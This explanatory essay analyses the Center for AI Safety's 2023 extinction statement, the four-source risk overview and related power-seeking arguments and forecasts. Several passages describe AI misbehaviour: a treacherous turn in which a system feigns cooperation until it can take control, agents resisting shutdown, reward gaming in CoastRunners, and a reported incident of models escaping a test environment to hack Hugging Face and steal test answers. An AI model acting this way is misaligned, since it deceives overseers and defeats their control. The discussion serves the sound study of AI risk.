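# Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety on catastrophic AI risk: the 2023 statement, the four risk sources and the natural selection argument

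## Background: the Center for AI Safety and the argument it departed from

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a vast scale, including human extinction. For a long time, discussion of it centred on one scenario, in which a machine far more intelligent than people acquires goals its makers never intended and takes power from them. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he directs, published three texts in which that scenario is one hazard among several, and competition between companies and between states accounts for much of the danger. It is debatable whether these texts make a case that AI threatens humanity's survival or assert the threat and list hazards.

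Hendrycks has a doctorate in computer science from UC Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is based in San Francisco. According to its own introduction, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it does safety research, trains people for the field and advocates safety standards. A rule in CAIS's *Research Projects* bars work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Hendrycks is still active in the policy debate. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that he wanted a pause in training frontier models, the most capable of their day.

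The earliest of the three texts is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, dated 28 March 2023. In it he argues that competition will favour AI systems that spread at human expense. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May and places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) grouped the dangers under four sources in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

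Both papers have nearly the same footnote on their opening page, in which the authors say they usually write for empirical AI researchers but simplified this paper's style for a wide audience. The statement has a more mixed readership. Its preamble mentions experts, journalists, policymakers and the public, and says the statement is meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts share that concern. (Common knowledge means that each worried expert knows of the others, and knows that they know.) So CAIS was writing partly for people who already agreed with it and had kept quiet.

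### The misalignment argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known version of the older argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each.

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed Bostrom's compact version of the argument from three premises. They are that a superintelligent system would be able to bring every resource on Earth, including humans, under its control, that its intelligence would not determine its goals, and that whatever its goals were, it would probably try to acquire as many physical resources as it could. If all three are true, extinction is a plausible default outcome of building such a system. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already named the claim about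 goals the orthogonality thesis and the claim about resources the instrumental convergence thesis. Carlsmith's report develops the argument more slowly and shows more clearly what supports each step.

Carlsmith's argument begins with developers building AI agents that make and carry out plans. These agents would outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion, and their picture of the world would include what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He expects strong incentives to build them because many useful tasks seem to require planning.

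However, training does not reliably give these agents the goals their developers intend. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that someone would detect. Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for behaviour that goes wrong because of the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. He compares a misaligned system, which is competent at something its designers do not want, to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

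A wrong goal is not necessarily very dangerous in itself. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. People may suffer, but the future of humanity is not at stake. The danger grows if the system also tries to take over outside computers to improve its calculations, or resists the engineers who come to remove it. Most goals give a planning agent a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because it can achieve less without computing power or money, and nothing once humans have switched it off. This is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, also counted greater intelligence, better technology and the protection of the agent's existing goals among the means that are useful for most goals.

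Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence. Researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to seize the ramp first and lock it away. This shows that AI agents can learn to gather resources in pursuit of an unrelated goal, but the demonstration is modest. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning was involved, and the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

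People normally correct a machine that misbehaves, so the argument also depends on an agent that they fail to stop. Bostrom explains this failure with what he called the treacherous turn. A weak AI system cooperates, and does so better as it grows smarter, so its developers come to trust it. Once it is strong enough to prevail, it acts on its real aims. Good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems would probably misbehave visibly first, in what he calls warning shots, such as lying, breaking out of test environments or gaining unauthorised access. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried…* (Huo, 2026) has since reported an incident of this kind, a hack by OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Carlsmith still doubts that such warnings would be enough. Developers might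 patch the visible behaviour without changing the objective, more capable systems would be better at predicting what humans can catch, and some developers would continue for profit or advantage despite the warnings.

The last step is that humans could not win their power back. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. An agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, and if it succeeded it would have strong reason to keep the power it had taken. He does not treat its success as certain, because serious failures could bring recalls, new laws or bans, much as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all this would happen by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

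### Where critics found it weakest

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate prediction, how likely Carlsmith's premises were. Carlsmith (2023) published their probabilities next to his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each is the probability that a premise is true, given that the premises before it are true.

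| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build capable AI agents that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed agents seek power and do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 25% |
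| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 5 per cent (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05). The superforecasters' figures multiply to only about 0.2 per cent, so their direct estimate of 1 per cent does not quite fit their own answers. They were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment. They were less worried about what happens afterwards, and differed from him most on whether AI systems that do serious damage would go on to disempower everyone.

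Carlsmith moved only a little in their direction. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he pointed out that superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that run for decades. Both replies are reasonable. He had also noted in 2021 that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so multiplying their probabilities gives only a lower bound.

Philosophers have instead criticized instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the argument depends on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Money, for example, helps with almost any aim, but it does not follow that most people will try to take everyone else's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) restated the idea in terms of decision theory and found at least some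 truth in it. But he also found that it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its options brings more power. Whether a large fortune is more power than a seat in government, for instance, depends on what one wants to do. He concluded that the thesis predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception gives defenders of the argument only limited help, since the superforecasters mainly doubted whether any AI system would gain that much power.

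Some of Carlsmith's argument can be tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as narrower claims, for instance that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power. Experimenters can look for both in existing models. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would show whether power-seeking would end in humanity's permanent defeat.

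The older argument depends on the inner goals of machines that did not exist when it was written, and a sceptic can reject it at whichever step looks weakest. Someone who thinks the danger is real therefore has reasons to look for another argument. Hendrycks complained that earlier accounts relied on training flaws and fragile mechanisms. An argument from competition starts from the conduct of companies and states, which anyone can observe now, and it might still hold even if researchers learned to give an AI system exactly the goals they intended.

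Hendrycks's argument overlaps with Carlsmith's. Carlsmith had already dropped the assumption of a single dominant AI, arguing that many competing systems could push humans aside just as well. He had also warned that reckless developers would put pressure on careful ones. In his report, though, competition makes a technical failure worse, whereas Hendrycks treats it as a cause in its own right. Hendrycks offers a new account of why AI systems would come to act against human interests, but its defenders still have to show that the harm would be total and permanent, which is the part the superforecasters found hardest to believe.

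### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a vast scale from which humanity might still recover. The Black Death caused such harm. Hendrycks and colleagues put its toll at 200 million people, which they equate to four billion deaths today, yet the survivors' descendants rebuilt and became far more numerous and wealthy. An existential risk is a risk of harm from which humanity could never recover. Extinction is the obvious case, but Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia, which need not kill anyone. An example would be a government using AI for surveillance and censorship so thorough that no one could ever overthrow it.

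The two differ in permanence, so a death toll cannot determine which has occurred. Carlsmith uses a similar idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. People can still disagree about what qualifies. The superforecasters gave a 40 per cent probability to the premise that permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave it 95 per cent. He regards the premise as largely a question of ethics, and someone who expected the AI systems to build a good future might well deny it.

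When multiplied together, the superforecasters' answers imply a chance of about 10 per cent that misaligned AI systems will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and of about 0.2 per cent that they will cause an existential catastrophe. The lesser harm is thus about fifty times as likely. Evidence that AI could do enormous damage does not by itself show that humanity would never recover from it.

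### Asserting, listing and arguing

An engineer who worries about a bridge can declare it unsafe, list the ways such bridges fail, such as corrosion or flooding, or measure the cables and calculate that they will probably not bear the load. Her declaration is worth something if she knows bridges, but it gives the listener nothing to check. The list tells the maintenance crew where to look, though every item on it might be very improbable. Only the calculation gives a reason to expect a collapse, with steps that another engineer could check for mistakes.

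CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* is an assertion in this sense. It contains no premises, and any force it has comes from the people who signed it. The *Overview* is mostly a list, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They write that they outline many possible catastrophes, some more likely than others and some "mutually incompatible", because they want to ask what could go wrong before it does. That is a sensible way to plan for emergencies, but a list of any length cannot yield a probability unless someone estimates how likely the entries are and allows for those that exclude one another. The *Overview* also contains arguments about particular hazards, some of them detailed.

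*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is the only one of the three texts that is an argument throughout. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

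## The one-sentence statement of May 2023 and the missing argument

The Center for AI Safety's statement is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The rest of the page consists of a short preamble and the signatories' names.

The statement made news because of who signed it. More than 350 people had signed when it came out, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes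 that Meta's leaders had not signed. Elon Musk had not signed either, according to Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'*. But not signing did not always mean dismissing the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects personal estimates, lists Musk's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10 to 30 per cent, about the same as Hinton's and Amodei's.

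The signatures served both of CAIS's aims, open discussion and common knowledge, even though the statement gave no argument. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of the American public supported the statement and 26 per cent opposed it. Opponents most often objected that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more.

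### What a signatory had to believe

The sentence doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, and it gives no probability, date or policy. The headline of CAIS's press release went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who thought nuclear war far more likely than an AI catastrophe could still have signed the statement, because it compares the priority the risks should get, not their size.

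To reach its conclusion, a reader needs roughly three premises:

1. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is not negligible.
2. People can make that chance smaller.
3. A chance of extinction that is not negligible, and that people can reduce, deserves the kind of priority that pandemics and nuclear war deserve.

Someone who was 99 per cent sure that humanity would survive AI could still accept the first premise and sign the statement sincerely, provided they accepted weighing small chances of enormous losses by expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a measure that cut that chance by a tenth would save eight million lives in expectation.

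So the signatories did not need to agree on much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hendrycks's estimate of the risk at over 80 per cent, Bengio's at 20 and Hinton's at 10 to 20, though the outcome being estimated varies from extinction to a permanent loss of power. An 80 per cent risk makes it hard to justify building the technology at all, but some people will accept a 10 per cent risk for the benefits if developers take care. The signatories' reasons could also conflict. A virologist might sign because she fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, and she might want a few well-guarded companies to keep the best models to themselves. A political scientist might sign because she fears what those companies, or the government that controls them, would do with such power. Both accept all three premises, but each would oppose the other's policy.

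### The critics and the replies

In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, made the most direct complaint about the missing argument. He knew many of the signatories and thought them solid scientists who meant well, but said they had offered "no tangible scenario" for extinction. Extinction, he wrote, "is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations", and those who make the claim should supply them. Of the eight categories of risk that CAIS listed elsewhere on its website, only weaponisation seemed to him capable of ending the species, and there CAIS's main worry appeared to be chemical weapons, which are already banned. A ban may not stop a terrorist, but it is also hard to see how chemical weapons would kill everyone. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023), a prominent AI researcher, also could not see how AI would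 lead to extinction. Out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, he began asking people who thought it might.

The missing policy bothered the economist Tyler Cowen more. If scientists announced that an asteroid was heading for Earth, Cowen wrote in *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, they would surely propose specific ways to deflect it. He suspected that the statement was short because its signatories could not agree on anything more. He also thought it might backfire, because talk of extinction would bring in national security officials, who put defeating foreign adversaries first and would conclude that American AI must stay ahead. If he is right, the statement could intensify the AI race that Hendrycks regards as a main source of the danger.

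CAIS's defenders can answer that a text written to collect signatures is the wrong place to look for reasons. Hendrycks had published his natural selection paper two months earlier, and the *Overview* came out within weeks. In an email the week of the statement, he described "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. This shows that Hendrycks had an argument, but it is a weaker defence of the statement, because Hinton, Altman and the other signatories signed the sentence, not his papers, and may have had quite different arguments in mind. Their signatures therefore can't make up for any weaknesses in the papers.

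Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, attacked the third premise on the grounds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger instead depends on some future scientific advance, which they believed was most signatories' view, the harms AI is already causing should come first. They added that people who use AI recklessly or maliciously will be able to do whatever a rogue AI could do, and much sooner.

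The first half of the dilemma has a good answer, which Cowen himself calls "perfectly legitimate". A company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. The second half was stronger in 2023 than it is now. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Even in 2023, a distant danger could have called for early work if the remedy would take decades to build. The point about malicious users still holds, but only against someone who takes "extinction from AI" to mean extinction by rogue AI. The statement is vague enough to cover a person who releases an AI-designed virus.

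Others thought the statement drew attention away from present harms. Ng cites Matteo Wong's article in *The Atlantic*, "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", and adds that regulators who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy, transparency and antitrust laws, which would be less convenient for technology companies. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also opposed making extinction risk a global priority. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. That is generally true, but a legislature's time is limited, and whether one concern has crowded out another is a factual question. *Attention on existential risk from AI* collects such claims and concludes that the distraction has probably not happened. If it had, that would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

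### Whether the signatures are evidence

When ten doctors agree on a diagnosis, a patient can reasonably trust them without understanding their reasoning. Perhaps the public should trust Hinton and Bengio in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 2023 signatures as support for a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. This overstates what the signatures show, if only because the 2023 statement does not mention misalignment.

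Doctors have also seen many patients and learned whether their diagnoses were right, whereas nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The signatories' knowledge of AI systems helps them judge what the next ones may be able to do, but much of the risk depends on how governments, armies and markets respond. Technical skill also doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about risk. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This is a reason to doubt the confidence of some unworried experts at least as much as that of the worried ones.

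The 350 signatures are also not independent findings, since many signatories work together, read the same papers and know one another's opinions. CAIS wanted each signature to make the next one easier, which is a good way to draw out views that people had kept to themselves, but also to get people to sign because Hinton had. CAIS verified signatories' identities by email or personal contact, but a petition counts only those who agree, so it cannot show what share of the field they represent. Ng quotes the computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought that a large, quiet majority did not share the signatories' fears.

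The company heads' signatures are the hardest to interpret. Lazar and colleagues suspected them of seeking rules that would entrench their own power. But warning that your product may kill everyone is an odd way to promote it, and most academics on the list had no AI company to protect. Still, the executives' signatures are weak evidence of what they believe, because the sentence commits no company to anything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have given p(doom) estimates of around 10 to 25 per cent and have continued to develop AI regardless. They may not really believe their figures, or they may believe them and think that rivals would do worse.

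The signatures show that some serious experts worry about extinction, but surveys are better evidence of how opinion is spread. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of AI advances. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. The survey took place in autumn 2023, after the statement had been in the news for months, so the answers are not wholly independent of it. About 15 per cent of those invited took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and some researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the results were biased towards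 alarm.

The result depends greatly on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. Much of that gap probably reflects who chose to attend, and people who sign a petition are also self-selected. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to learn whether the few powerful voices in the public debate represent the rest, and found widely divergent views.

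*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the newest large set of forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The scenarios include a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

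| Forecasters | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | about 3% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, slow progress | median 2% |
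| AI experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, rapid progress | median 10% |

The last two rows concern catastrophic rather than existential risk, but they give some support to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Some of that may be double counting, since an AI-designed pandemic is both an AI risk and a pandemic risk. Together, the figures support the first premise for anyone who regards a few per cent as more than negligible. They do not show how extinction would come about, and most are far below Hendrycks's own estimate.

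Individual estimates have become more alarming since, but they are hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* also mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates differ in time frame and conditions, averaging them with Hubinger's figure would not give the probability of any specific event.

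### Two later letters that make demands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Hinton, who had also signed the 2023 statement, signed this one alongside Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

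A paragraph of context lists what people fear from machines that outperform all humans at nearly every mental task, from economic obsolescence to extinction, but it does not explain why any of these fears would come true. However, the demand needs less support than the 2023 sentence did, because it shifts the burden of proof. Regulators can keep a new drug off the market without showing that it is deadly, and a supporter of the ban can likewise say that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe. Someone who sees no plausible danger will still ask why AI should have to be shown to be safe in advance when most software does not.

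"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of AI companies, comes closer to an argument. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its 1,224 signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They add that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A critic can dispute each of these premises separately. One of them, competition, is also a premise in Hendrycks's papers.

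The signatories also had a recent example of lost control. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Meta's chief scientist signed, whereas no leader of Meta had signed the 2023 statement. Because the signatories came from a handful of companies, outsiders could also estimate their share of the staff. A count that Mowshowitz quotes gives 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 at OpenAI and 1.9 at Google and its DeepMind division. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or feared for their jobs. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

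The letter does not use the word "extinction", and Mowshowitz thinks its organisers were right to leave it out, since people could then sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" was too vague, because it could refer to models that break out and hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity altogether. The employees explain how people might lose control of AI development, which neither earlier statement does. But readers still need a reason to think that AI systems beyond human control would destroy humanity or leave it unable to recover.

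## Four sources of catastrophe, with competition as the main one

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* came out a few weeks after the one-sentence statement and gives many of the reasons that the statement lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the risks into four groups by cause. The first is malicious use, where people use AI to do harm on purpose. The second is the AI race, where competition may push companies and states to take risks that none of them wants. The third is organisational risk, where a developer may cause an accident. The fourth is rogue AI, where a system could pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They describe these causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively. Only the fourth depends on the misalignment argument, so a reader who finds that argument far-fetched can still worry about the other three.

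### What could go wrong

Malicious use becomes more dangerous as AI makes deadly skills more common. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens. They reason that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so if AI assistants multiplied it by a hundred, the risk would also rise a hundredfold. That holds only if the newcomers are as likely as today's experts to want a pandemic and as able to start one. The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. An attacker would still have to make and spread the chemicals.

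One remedy is for developers to restrict access by keeping their most dangerous models on their own servers and checking who their customers are. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments could take this too far. A state that alone controlled the strongest AI could use it to watch and censor everyone, which they also count as malicious use.

In an AI race, each side hands more control to machines because it fears falling behind. An army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that lets machines decide. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that American missiles were on their way, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if an AI system had been in control, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. They propose common safety rules, treaties with verification and perhaps a single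 international project to develop advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, so that no country loses by being careful.

Accidents can happen even without competition. OpenAI researchers training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers once accidentally reversed the sign of its reward while cleaning up their code, and overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, such as outside testers, monitoring and information security, so that if one layer misses an error, another will probably catch it. The layers protect less if a single cause, such as a rushed deadline, weakens them all.

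"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes several ways a rogue AI could end up with the wrong goals. In proxy gaming, developers cannot measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure, and the system scores well without doing what they intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players also earn points by hitting targets. The agent never finished the race. It hit the same three targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, and earned more points than it could have by following the course.

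Goal drift is a change in a system's goals over time. People who want money for what it buys sometimes end up wanting it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI system that often succeeds after gaining power might likewise come to want power for its own sake, though they call their discussion of goal drift the most speculative in the paper. Their proposed remedies for rogue AI include an off-switch that the United States, Britain, China and other countries would set up together so that they could shut down AI systems worldwide.

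A wrong goal threatens humanity only if the system also gains power. Here the authors draw on Carlsmith and give three premises, which they call "plausible but not certain":

1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still be attractive to deploy.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

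If all three premises are true, they write, AI could disempower humanity. But the premises don't imply that any agent will get the power it seeks. Carlsmith had a separate premise for that step, which the shorter version omits even though it most needed defending. The superforecasters gave that premise a probability of only 5 per cent.

### Why the race comes first

The four sources can make one another worse. In one of the paper's examples, a company in an AI race skimps on information security, and one of its models leaks to someone with malicious intent. In another, a hurried research team mistakes progress in AI capabilities for progress in safety, and the company releases a system it cannot control.

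This helps to explain the paper's boldest claim, that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that companies and states failed to cooperate to end AI races. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as their view and do not estimate how likely each cause is. The claim is also hard to interpret because a race can act through the other causes. If terrorists killed billions with a model that leaked because its developer was in a hurry, the race, the leak and the terrorists would all have contributed. The claim makes more sense as one about prevention, that stopping the races would reduce the risk more than anything else would. That is plausible for automated weapons and rushed products. It is less plausible for accidents, since a joint international project with no rivals could still be careless. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that the Challenger and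 Chernobyl disasters happened when competitive pressure was low.

Their example of a war shows best how competition could make people accept terrible risks. Military leaders believe that developing a certain AI system carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and that refraining carries a 99 per cent chance of losing the war. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rational leaders may go ahead. Let *D* be the loss from defeat and *E* the loss from extinction. If going ahead removes all risk of defeat, the expected losses are:

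- refraining: 0.99 × *D*
- going ahead: 0.10 × *E*

Going ahead has the smaller expected loss only if extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.10*E* < 0.99*D*). If the new system still left a 50 per cent chance, provided humanity survived, of losing the war, the limit would fall to 5.4 times.

A leader who counted every human life equally would refuse the gamble. Even if defeat meant the death of all 100 million people in the leader's country, extinction would kill eight billion, or 80 times as many. But for a leader who cares only about that country, extinction is no worse than the country's annihilation, so the gamble will be attractive. If the rival state then takes a separate 10 per cent gamble, the chance of extinction rises to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), and neither side can count on winning any longer.

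The figures are hypothetical, and the meaning of the 10 per cent figure changes. It is first the chance of losing control of AI weapons or leaking a pathogen, accidents that the authors say could lead to "catastrophe or even extinction". Two sentences later, it is the chance of extinction. If only one such accident in ten killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 1 per cent. Leaving lesser harms aside, going ahead would then minimise expected loss as long as extinction was less than 99 times as bad as defeat. Leaders would have more reason to build the system than in the original example because it would be safer.

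### Whether many routes make a case

The *Overview* does not give a probability for any of its scenarios. To illustrate, four routes to extinction with an assumed 2 per cent chance each would give a total risk of 2 per cent if they always occurred together, 7.8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴) if they were independent, and 8 per cent if no two could occur together. Overlap between scenarios therefore weakens the case, and the story of the leaked model belongs under three of the four headings. The *Overview* also admits that some of its scenarios exclude one another, but this does not weaken its case. The size of each risk matters more than the overlap. If each route had a 0.01 per cent chance, the total could not exceed 0.04 per cent, and readers cannot tell from the list which figure is nearer the truth.

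It also matters how far each route goes. The paper contains five short stories about how a disaster might unfold.

| Story | Source of risk | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | Malicious use | An AI-designed virus kills millions and may or may not be contained |
| Automated warfare | AI race | A false alarm starts a war that devastates both sides |
| Autonomous economy | AI race | People can no longer govern themselves or switch off the AI systems that replaced them |
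| Weak safety culture | Organisational risks | Terrorists use an AI system to steal nuclear and biological secrets |
| Treacherous turn | Rogue AIs | An AI system that is difficult or impossible to stop harms or kills people in its way |

Humanity might recover from three of these catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, and they point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. But to cause extinction, a virus that spread as fast would also have to kill nearly everyone it infected and reach people in the most remote places.

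The other two stories depend on AI systems that nobody can switch off. In the treacherous turn, a deceptive system takes control. In the autonomous economy, people gradually hand over control, and Hendrycks's natural selection argument is meant to explain why this would end badly. Permanent tyranny is another route to existential catastrophe and doesn't require a rogue AI. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, and the authors argue that AI could give a regime more continuity. This is a reason to expect dictatorships to last longer, but a permanent one would also have to survive wars, rebellions and its own mistakes.

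Hendrycks and colleagues reply that harms compound. Disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated power already do damage, and AI could worsen them until humanity could not recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh states this idea more clearly. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an existential catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. On the accumulative view, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. Cristianini had asked for a specific explanation of extinction, but an accumulative catastrophe might not have a single explanation. Defenders of the accumulative view still need to explain where the threshold lies and why societies would not repair one harm before the next arrived.

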